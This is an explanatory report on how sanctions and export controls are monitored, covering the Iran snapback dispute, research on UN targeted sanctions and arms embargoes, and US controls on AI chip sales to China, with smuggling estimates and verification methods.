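The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the UN sanctions on Iran but included a "snapback" procedure that reversed the usual effect of a veto. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains that a 30-day period starts when a party to the deal tells the Council that Iran has seriously broken its commitments. The old sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes within that time to continue the relief. Russia and China therefore could not preserve the relief with a veto, and needed nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or the United States.

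Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. A Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September. By the Western account, the sanctions returned on 27 September, along with the 1737 committee, which the Council had created in 2006, and its panel of experts.

Russia and China do not accept that UN sanctions on Iran have returned. They say that the three European countries that requested the return had lost the right to do so by breaking the nuclear deal themselves, and that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal in 2018. They also point out that resolution 2231, which had endorsed the deal, expired on 18 October 2025. The expiry matters only if the European request was invalid, because a valid request would have restored the sanctions three weeks earlier. Most Council members think the request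 was valid, but neither side has obtained a court ruling.

The 1737 committee has been mostly inactive since then. Its draft report for the nine months to June 2026 recorded no meetings, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). The committee did process 13 requests to exempt money from the asset freeze. Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee, but they let the exemptions, which eased the sanctions, go ahead. They blocked an American proposal to update the sanctions list, the appointment of the panel and the draft report itself, all of which would have strengthened the sanctions.

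They have not been able to keep the subject off the Council's agenda, because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes. In March 2026 Russia called a vote on whether the Council could discuss it and lost by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Renewing a panel can be vetoed, and the vetoes of 17 September ended the Iran panel's mandate before it had any members. By the Western account, the committee survived because it has no fixed term. On 1 December the Council again failed to agree on its monthly programme because of a proposed briefing by the committee's chair, according to allAfrica's *How Liberia Plans to Steer the Choice of the Next UN Secretary-General*.

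The International Atomic Energy Agency can't replace the panel because it inspects nuclear material, while the panel would also have investigated arms deals and finance. Iran has also denied the agency's inspectors access. In September the agency's board voted 23 to three to refer Iran to the Council, its first such referral in 20 years, as Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports. Russia and China voted against the referral, and China blamed the crisis mainly on American military strikes and economic pressure.

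Governments that accept the sanctions have turned to their own laws. According to Anews' *Canada resurrects sanctions against Iranian entities* (2026), on 10 November Canada reimposed sanctions on 11 Iranian entities, including the national oil company and several banks, under regulations that do not depend on the 1737 committee. The regulations bind people in Canada and Canadians abroad, but not Chinese banks or Russian arms makers.

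*US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States began pushing for a new multilateral body on Iran around the start of October. One option is a team like the MSMT. It could also collect intelligence and publish names, but it would have a harder time persuading other governments to act. A government that receives an MSMT notice about North Korean workers can dispute the facts, but it can't easily deny that the Council banned their employment. A government that receives a notice about Iranian missile parts can cite two permanent members who say that no ban exists.

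## What comparisons across many embargoes show

Rhodesia and South Africa each changed course while under pressure from sanctions, war and diplomacy, so neither case can show how much the embargo contributed. Researchers have tried to get around this by comparing many embargoes. If targets give way more often under some conditions than others, the pattern may show how much embargoes contribute.

### Sixty-three episodes

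A well-known comparison comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials directed by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert. The comparison covers UN sanctions since 1991 that restrict particular people, goods or regions rather than all of a country's trade. The consortium divided 23 sanctions regimes into 63 episodes, five of them for Somalia alone, starting a new one whenever the Security Council changed the measures or their main purpose or target. *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016) points out that journalists and officials usually judge a regime such as "the sanctions against Iran" as a whole, which hides successes and failures within a long regime.

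The consortium judged each episode against up to three purposes, which the UN also uses: coercion, constraint and signalling. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker and Hudáková, 2015) sets out the scoring. For each purpose, researchers scored the outcome from 1 to 5 and the contribution of UN sanctions to it from 0 to 5, where 0 meant the sanctions had made things worse. An episode counted as effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3.

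Whether an episode counts as effective can depend on a one-point difference in how researchers score the contribution of sanctions. For example, a rebel group might meet most of the Council's demands, which earns a 4 for outcome. If the researchers think an army offensive mattered most, sanctions get a 2 for contribution and the episode counts as ineffective, but if they think sanctions reinforced the offensive, the contribution is a 3 and the episode counts as effective.

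| Purpose | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Constrain | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| Signal | 27% | 30% | 43% |

(A second table in the same paper gives 25.4% for effective signalling, which is what one fewer success among 63 episodes would produce.)

The 10% figure for coercion represents five episodes. In four of them, sanctions helped persuade Eritrea to stop arming Al-Shabaab, rebels in Sierra Leone to admit peacekeepers, and parties in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Côte d'Ivoire to go through with elections. The fifth is Libya from 1999 to 2003, when the sanctions were suspended. The promise of relief, and the threat of losing it, presumably influenced Libya's behavior.

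The 27% figure for constraint is roughly the share of episodes in which sanctions had a noticeable effect on supply, not the share in which they stopped the forbidden trade, because an outcome score of 4 requires only higher costs for the target and minor changes in its strategy.

Averaged over the three purposes, the success rate is 22%. Broader studies, which include comprehensive sanctions and those imposed by single countries, usually find a success rate of about a third. The two figures are hard to compare because the 22% average weights successful signalling and successful coercion equally, and signalling is easier. Biersteker and Hudáková acknowledge that this inflates the average.

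Results also varied with the Council's aim. Sanctions constrained terrorism in two-thirds of the relevant episodes, but the consortium rated none of the seven episodes concerning the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea effective for any purpose. Its ratings stop before the 2015 Iran deal, and according to the same paper, the prospect of sanctions relief was widely credited with helping the negotiations. The numerical database dates from 2013. The Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* page announced an update for 2025–26.

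*Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2013) reported that, in the consortium's early results, arms embargoes were ineffective when the Council used them alone, while bans on commodities such as diamonds appeared highly effective. In at least eight episodes an arms embargo was the only sanction, including the first embargoes on Liberia, Rwanda and Somalia, and the consortium's later ratings classed none of the eight as effective for any purpose. But the Council often imposes an arms embargo as its first response to a war, when the fighters are least ready to stop, so some of these failures may be due to the timing.

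### Arms embargoes year by year

*United Nations Arms Embargoes*, a 2007 study by Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman with two colleagues at Uppsala University, examined all 27 mandatory arms embargoes that the Council imposed from 1990 to 2006. It treated arms flows and target behaviour as separate questions.

The evidence on arms flows comes from case studies of 17 embargoes, because data on small arms and rebel groups were too poor for statistical analysis. Most of the illegal arms were rifles and ammunition from surplus stocks in Europe, which reached the target through brokers, corrupt officials and false papers. In West Africa the embargoes did not raise the price of arms enough to make the fighters seek a lasting peace, but they sometimes caused shortages. During Liberia's first civil war, periods when ammunition ran low coincided with peace talks, and fighting started again when supplies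 resumed.

The former Yugoslavia shows how little monitoring can do against governments that want an embargo to fail. The arms embargo there had elaborate international monitoring, but several states arranged deliveries anyway because they thought the embargo favoured the Serbs, who already held most of the old army's weapons. The United States tacitly approved Iranian shipments to the Bosnian government.

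To measure target behaviour, the researchers asked in each year of each embargo whether the target had moved towards what the Council wanted. In wars, they looked at battle violence and the implementation of peace agreements. Where the Council's goal was to support a legitimate government, they looked at political statements and violence against civilians. For threats to global security, such as terrorism or nuclear weapons, they looked at the target's statements and actions.

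Targets improved their behaviour in 32 of 127 embargo years, or 25.2%. The rate was 24.3% in years with strong UN monitoring and enforcement, meaning more than a sanctions committee, so these measures seemed to make no difference. But this comparison mixes very different targets. In the table below, the figures for global security and for years without strong monitoring were calculated by subtraction from totals published by Fruchart and colleagues.

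| Embargoes | Strong UN monitoring | Other years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 of 70 improved (24.3%) | 15 of 57 (26.3%) |
| Wars and support for governments | 17 of 53 (32.1%) | 12 of 47 (25.5%) |
| Global security | 0 of 17 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Monitoring looks slightly harmful across all the embargoes, but slightly helpful when the global security cases are left out. The difference comes from 17 closely monitored years in those cases, many of them in Iraq, with no improvement. The measure counted Saddam Hussein's quarrels with the inspectors as bad behaviour but did not capture the decline of his nuclear programme, which was an effect on supply.

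Even the more favourable comparison is weak. If the researchers had judged four of the 17 improved years differently, the monitored embargoes would have done worse than the others. The years are also not independent, since one long peace process can account for several of them.

Other conditions were more strongly associated with improvement. In the wars and government cases, targets improved in 47.1% of the years when UN peacekeepers were present, compared with 29% of all years. They improved in 36.4% of the years when they could use few of their land borders without the neighbour's permission. Seven of the 12 sudden or forced changes of leader, including the fall of Slobodan Milošević and the death of Jonas Savimbi, coincided with better behaviour.

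The researchers acknowledge that the peacekeeping result may arise because the UN sends peacekeepers where the parties are already willing to stop fighting, rather than because peacekeepers calm a conflict. Cause and effect could be reversed in the border result too, since a group that has given up fighting no longer needs smuggling routes. Peacekeepers have also occasionally supplied the people they were watching, through theft, seizure or deliberate sale. Still, the researchers thought UN monitoring had more effect when peacekeepers had a mandate to enforce the embargo, which makes practical sense because they can seize a cargo that a panel could only describe.

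### Whether supplier states comply

An embargo can fail to change its target's behavior even if nearly every government obeys it. Bove and Bohmelt (2021) note in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* that several big arms exporters are among the most vocal supporters of humanitarian export controls, which gives some reason to check what those governments sell.

In *Stopping the legal flow of weapons* (2013), Jennifer Erickson examined recorded transfers of small arms and major weapons between 1981 and 2004. She found that governments imposing an embargo did, on average, reduce their exports to the target without costly formal enforcement, though she allows that enforcement might improve compliance further. If embargoes still fail, she suggests, it may be because they are aimed at especially difficult targets or because illicit weapons keep arriving.

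In *Arming the Embargoed* (2010), Matthew Moore asked why some states keep supplying weapons to countries under embargo, and looked for the answer in the suppliers' own interests and their relations with the target. The two approaches are compatible, because suppliers can show restraint on average while a few governments with strong reasons to help the target supply most of what it needs, as South Africa did for Rhodesia.

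Erickson's result is somewhat reassuring about ordinary exporting states, which seem to comply without much supervision. It also implies that a committee gains little by writing to all governments equally, because the violations that matter probably involve only a few of them. Recorded transfers don't show how much those few send secretly.

### Looking for smuggling in share prices

In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (2010), Stefano DellaVigna and Eliana La Ferrara looked for secret sales by studying the share prices of weapons makers on days when fighting in a country under embargo suddenly became more or less violent. They reasoned that investors may know or suspect things about a company that customs officers don't.

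Suppose a rifle maker is worth $100 million when peace talks in an embargoed country collapse without warning. If the company obeys the embargo, this is mildly bad news, because the Council will keep the embargo longer and legal sales will have to wait. Investors might then value the company at $99 million. If it is secretly selling to one side, more fighting means more orders, and investors who suspect this might value it at $103 million. If share prices in general rose by 1% that day, the researchers would subtract that from the company's 3% rise, leaving about 2% unexplained.

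One such rise is not proof, since a takeover rumour could cause it. The test becomes informative when, across many companies and events, share prices rise on news of war and fall on news of peace.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara found no significant effect for weapons makers as a whole, but a large one for companies based in countries with high corruption and little openness about arms sales. Legal purchases by neighbouring countries, which may rise when a war gets worse, do not easily explain this difference because they should also help companies in less corrupt, more transparent countries.

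The method covers only companies with publicly traded shares. It therefore misses much of the illegal supply that Fruchart and colleagues describe, which came from old government stockpiles and was sold by brokers without traded shares. It also misses any sale that investors do not suspect. A sanctions committee could use the results to decide which companies to ask about, but no court would accept them as proof of a sale.

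### The effect of monitoring itself

None of these studies was designed to isolate the effect of a monitoring body. In 2016 the scholars Michael Brzoska and George Lopez wrote that sanctions regimes with panels of experts were generally more effective than those without. Security Council Report repeats the claim but gives no figures. The Sanctions & Security Research Project lists expert monitoring among its conditions for success, but only when the experts recommend improvements and the Council acts on them early. Council members have often ignored the experts' advice, so many panels would not meet that condition.

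The consortium's ratings allow a rough test of Brzoska and Lopez's claim. Four of the coercive successes, all except Libya, came in regimes that had experts at the time. This fits the claim, but by the 2000s the Council was giving panels to most of its African regimes, so failures would tend to have one too.

Comparing the same regime before and after it gained a panel is more informative. The table below combines the consortium's ratings with the dates of the panels in Fruchart and colleagues' study.

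| Target | Last episode before the panel | First episode with the panel | Sanctions added at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone's rebels (2000) | Ineffective for all purposes | Effective for all purposes | Diamond ban |
| Liberia (2001) | Ineffective for all purposes | Coercion mixed, the rest effective | Diamond and travel bans |
| Somalia (2002) | Ineffective for all purposes | Ineffective for all purposes | None |
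| Darfur, Sudan (2005) | Ineffective for all purposes | Ineffective for all purposes | Travel ban and asset freeze |

The ratings improved in two of the four regimes, and in both the Council banned diamond exports at about the time it appointed the panel. The ratings stayed the same where the Council added a panel without a commodity ban. Angola fits this pattern. The consortium found sanctions effective at constraining UNITA in the 1998–99 episode, when the Council banned UNITA's diamonds. The Angola panel did not start work until the second half of 1999.

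This suggests that cutting off a target's income mattered more than investigating it. But five regimes are too few to be sure, and a commodity ban is not always enough. Somalia's later charcoal ban did not lead to an effective rating. The effects of bans and investigations are also hard to separate, because one panel's findings led to the ban on Liberia's diamonds, and a later panel's investigations could help customs officers see how smugglers were evading it.

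Sierra Leone also had British troops, and Liberia's president was fighting a rebel army that was still receiving weapons. UN sanctions usually coincide with other pressures. In the consortium's data, diplomacy accompanied them in 97% of episodes, sanctions by regional organisations in 77%, peacekeeping in 59% and military force in 55%. With only 63 episodes, few differ in just one of these respects, so statistical methods can do little to separate the effects of UN sanctions from those of the other measures.

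### Hard cases and hidden violations

The Council tends to send investigators where violations are serious, so monitored embargoes may do worse than others even if the monitoring helps. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found more suspicious share price movements in conflicts that the UN had investigated more often. The UN probably investigated those conflicts more because they involved more smuggling.

Studying only imposed embargoes creates a selection effect, because it leaves out targets that improved after a threat and keeps those that did not respond. Fruchart and colleagues identified 21 public threats to impose an arms embargo. In two cases, North Korea in 1993 and Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2005, the target's behaviour improved enough in the short term that no embargo followed.

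A different problem is that counts of reported violations include only those the monitors found. In the invented embargo below, a panel operates only during the second year.

| Year | Illegal shipments | Share detected | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no panel | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2, panel at work | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| 3, panel closed | 90 | 10% | 9 |

The panel deters smugglers and cuts actual smuggling by 40%, but reported violations triple. When the panel closes, smuggling rises by half and reports fall to their lowest level. A government that judged the embargo by reported violations would wrongly conclude that the panel had made smuggling worse and that closing it had helped.

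Researchers can sometimes correct for this if two groups search separately. Suppose customs officers found 20 shipments in the second year, and ten of them were also among the panel's 30. The officers thus found a third of the panel's shipments. If the two searches were independent, the officers probably found a third of all shipments, which puts the total at 60. But if both groups relied on the same tips, they would find many of the same shipments and the estimate would be too low. With 15 shipments in common, it would be 40.

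Panels can also bias a study in the opposite direction. The consortium drew on panel reports for some of its judgements, and its scale gives sanctions more credit if the target admits to feeling them. A panel that interviews defectors is more likely to record such an admission. If two embargoes had identical effects, the one with a panel might score higher because the panel recorded better evidence of them. This could account for part of the advantage that Brzoska and Lopez reported.

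A stronger test would use cases where monitoring stopped while the embargo continued. Russia's hold on appointments to the Central African Republic panel in 2023 and its veto of the North Korea panel in 2024 come close to this, but neither interruption was random, since both panels had been looking into Russia's own dealings. Researchers would also need a measure of supply that did not come from the panels, such as satellite images of ships or the local price of ammunition. If ammunition became cheaper after a panel stopped work, while the fighting and the rest of the sanctions stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the panel had been keeping some ammunition out.

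## How controls on advanced chips are monitored

No UN resolution restricts the sale of AI chips to China. The controls are national laws, mostly American, though allies such as the Netherlands and Japan have their own rules on chipmaking machines. A country such as Malaysia therefore has no duty under the UN Charter to enforce the American controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, points out that dealers in China who sell smuggled chips break no Chinese law.

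The United States makes up for some of this by applying its own law abroad. A company in Singapore that resells a controlled chip without the necessary licence violates American export rules even if no American takes part. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of dual-use exports, can fine the company. Prosecutors can charge its managers, but they need another government to arrest and extradite anyone who stays abroad. In November 2026 BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Rhodesia committee could never agree to recommend such pressure on South Africa and Portugal.

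### The rules in December 2026

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers often compare others to, does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832.

The United States allows some sales of advanced chips to China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse applications to sell them there. It now decides case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP (total processing performance) and under a limit on memory speed, according to the text of its rule. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States and screen their customers, and they may ship no more than half as many to China as to American buyers,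 according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that by May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to China. U.S. records mark these approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to October, but in November it said it had stopped, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for China's permission to enter the mainland. The main obstacles to licensed sales are therefore Nvidia's halt and China's import limits.

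A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad instead of buying them. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

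Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s. If it rents 700 to a Chinese company, it provides 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold. If it rents out 800, it provides 12.7 million, and anyone who sells it more chips needs a licence. A smaller centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 chips to the same company provides only 9.5 million TPP, but BIS says a 2023 rule already covers chips for a data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half of its computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats this reading as a retroactive ban that will surprise many companies.

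The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two connected sites. Centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States. It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

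The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they or their suppliers meet monthly reporting requirements. Sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every party is on an approved list. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that BIS will judge applications for the first five countries partly by how well their governments enforce export controls and cooperate with BIS. This gives those governments a reason to help even though the Charter does not oblige them to. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

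### From the designer to the data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a specialised factory called a foundry makes it, and other companies package it and build it into a server. The server may go straight to a data centre, or it may first pass through one of a few large distributors and then one of many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this chain and the documents it produces. The table below combines that account with the reporting duties in the November rule.

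| Who keeps the record | What it contains | How BIS can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Identity of certain chip designers that use it | Quarterly reports |
| Exporter, such as Nvidia or a server builder | Licence, invoice, serial numbers, the buyer's statement of use | BIS holds the licence and the electronic export filing, and can ask for the rest |
| Carrier | Bill of lading or air waybill, tracking data | On request |
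| Foreign reseller | Orders, invoices, delivery addresses | On request, often with another government's help |
| Data centre | Chips on site, names of customers, computing time sold | Through the seller, a licence condition or a visit |

Chips become harder to track once they reach a reseller. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they know that it plans to divert the chips. They must investigate warning signs, such as an order too large for the buyer's business, and may not deliberately avoid learning of such plans. But a shell company with plausible documents can pass these checks, and the seller then has no duty to track the server to its next owner.

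The rules do not generally require data centres to keep a list of the chips they hold. One BIS programme required such lists, and reports twice a year, in return for easier licensing. Avellar and Grunewald recommended extending that duty to others, but the November rule abolished the programme.

The rule did strengthen checks on who uses the chips. An exporter must now find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls them. If the centre can't or won't answer and the exporter ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. A data centre that doesn't answer can therefore lose its supply of chips, whereas the Rhodesia committee could only publish the names of governments that failed to reply.

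### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 chip, so chips of different speeds can be counted together. The middle estimate of 660,000, which combines two calculations, would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

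The first estimate starts with alleged cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these are from a case involving the server builder Super Micro, and most of the rest are from one involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raises it because most smuggling probably goes undetected.

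Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Three-quarters of the 141,000 in the Super Micro case, half of the 111,000 in the Megaspeed case and all 30,000 from the smaller cases add up to about 191,000. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000. It is 190,000 if they find 80%, and 1.5 million if they find 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its central rate of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

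The second calculation starts with dealers in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives a middle estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the first. The agreement is encouraging, but the calculations are not entirely independent because some of the same chips may appear in both.

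Monitors can also check for smuggling by comparing trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Mirror statistics exposed Rhodesian tobacco in the same way, although here the importing country has no reason to hide where the goods came from. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it. Some of the servers may contain no restricted chips, and others may have passed through a third country that Malaysia recorded as the destination.

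### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The charges remain allegations. According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, a front company bought $2.5 billion of servers and sent most of them to China through brokers. Prosecutors say $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025.

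The indictment also alleges that the group deceived inspectors by replacing servers already sent to China with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and copied serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an employee of the data centre's local law firm during the inspection. The method was not new. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that, according to journalists, smugglers who heard of a coming inspection had copied serial numbers from servers already in China and attached them to others.

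Nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed, which says it complies with export laws. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of their investigation, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out:

- **2024.** Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- **May 2025.** Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
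- **June 2025.** BIS agents and Singaporean police make an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview its chief executive. Nvidia stops selling to the company.
- **Later.** The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia had not visited. A complete register of serial numbers and locations would make it much easier to determine where they were.

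According to the joint statement, prosecutors have also charged 17 people in six other investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. That is far more than the Rhodesia committee's cases produced. BIS had advantages that the committee lacked, including prosecutors in its own government and the power to demand records from the main supplier. In the Megaspeed case, it also had help from Singapore, which could have refused.

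### Eleven officers abroad

In early 2026 BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, responsible for all dual-use goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If each officer visited two data centres a week for 45 weeks and did nothing else, they would make 990 visits a year. Agents can also fly in from the United States, but BIS can't watch every reseller and data centre with so few people.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not be enough, especially because the agency's technology is also outdated. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checking, though no such system exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it inspects would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would probably need to assign the auditors itself and repeat some of their checks.

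### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The ratings below are their judgements, not test results. "High" means that the method would be hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with links to a state. The last two columns add what a clean result would establish and how someone might cheat.

| Method | Rating | What a clean result establishes | Main weakness |
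|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | The papers agree on buyer, quantity and destination | Forgery and later resale |
| On-site inspection | High | The machines were there that day | Replicas and copied serial numbers |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Nobody removed the machines in view | Faked video |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Matching machines were there during the call | Faked video or labels |
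| Random return of chips | High | The chosen chips were probably nearby | Swapped serial numbers |
| Signal delay | High | The chip was within a certain distance | A stolen key or a chip that is switched off |
| Customer checks | Medium | The buyer has no known link to a banned owner | Front companies |
| Audits of customer checks | Medium | The seller did its checks | The same gaps in company data |
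| Comparing stated use with line of business | Low | The stated use is plausible | A front company with a suitable business |
| Compute audits | Medium | How much computing each customer received | Splitting work between providers |

**Site visits.** The alleged use of replica servers makes a high rating for on-site inspection look too high. Inspectors would be much harder to fool if they switched the machines on, because a working advanced AI chip can prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key, which is stronger evidence than a sticker. They do not need to test every server. If 300 of 1,000 servers are replicas, there is only about a 3% chance that ten picked at random will all be genuine. The inspectors must choose the ten themselves, and they need a reliable list of what should be there.

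Fixed cameras and video tours let auditors check a site without travelling to it, but AI software can now generate convincing fake live video. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. UN inspectors in Iraq used remote cameras at missile test stands, though they could also visit in person.

**Random returns.** BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central register and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to an American embassy or trade office. BIS would check the chip and send it back. Owners would lose little, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year. If 5% of the chips on the register were in China, 50 random requests would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip in 1,000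 was there, the chance would be 5%, so the method is better at detecting large-scale smuggling than small-scale smuggling. A smuggler might also fly a chip back from China in time, although Avellar and Grunewald would make this harder by requiring owners to use an established courier.

### Measuring distance by delay

A signal-delay check relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a random number to a chip, which signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km from the server for each millisecond of the round trip.

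Suppose a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip that should be across the strait in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 500 km away if the signal travelled by fibre, or 750 km if it travelled by radio at the full speed of light. The chip is therefore not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a round trip from there by fibre would take nearly 20 milliseconds.

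A slow answer is much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, a range that includes southern China as well as Malaysia. The chip may have moved, or the network may just be busy. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest answer, but if all the answers are slow, someone has to check the chip's location another way.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use a private high-speed line to make a distant chip seem closer. This works only if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. A verifier who allows 60 km per millisecond would place a chip that responds in 25 milliseconds within 1,500 km, although it could be 2,500 km away on a very direct line. Using the physical limit prevents this mistake but requires more servers close to the chips. A data centre 100 km from the Chinese border would have to respond to a server next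 door within one millisecond, and the chip may need longer than that just to sign the message.

The check locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from Malaysia while the chip worked in China. Anyone who took over the trusted server could fake the measurements. The method also can't find chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because it works only when they are switched on and connected.

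It would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Developers have already tested a simple version on H100s.

Nvidia has begun to use a similar method. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software uses data from the server and communication delays to assess whether a chip is where it should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), but it can't switch a chip off.

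Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not said what will happen to customers who refuse to cooperate (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping its customers, so BIS would need to check some of the results independently.

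### Checking customers and computing time

Location checks can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. To find such a customer, someone has to check who is paying and who owns the payer. Software can search company registers for links to banned owners, but it relies on the registers being complete and accurate. A new company with a local director and no public link to China may pass.

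A compute audit checks how much computation a data centre did for each customer. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time. If a customer uses 700 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is 700 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 7 × 10²³ operations. A dishonest provider could halve the total by reporting 20% instead of 40%. The auditor can compare the reported share with electricity use and check the 504,000 chip-hours against the customer's bills.

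The November rule is easier to audit because it limits the capacity a customer can use at one time. An auditor has to establish only how many chips the customer could use and how fast they are. But the rule doesn't limit how long the customer can use them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below 12 million TPP, yet gets six times as much computing as one that rents 1,400 for a month. It could also rent 700 from each of several unconnected providers, and none of them would know the total unless they shared customer data, as banks do to detect fraud. Nor can an auditor tell from a count of operations whether the customer was training a model for weapons research or for translation.

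### The Chip Security Act

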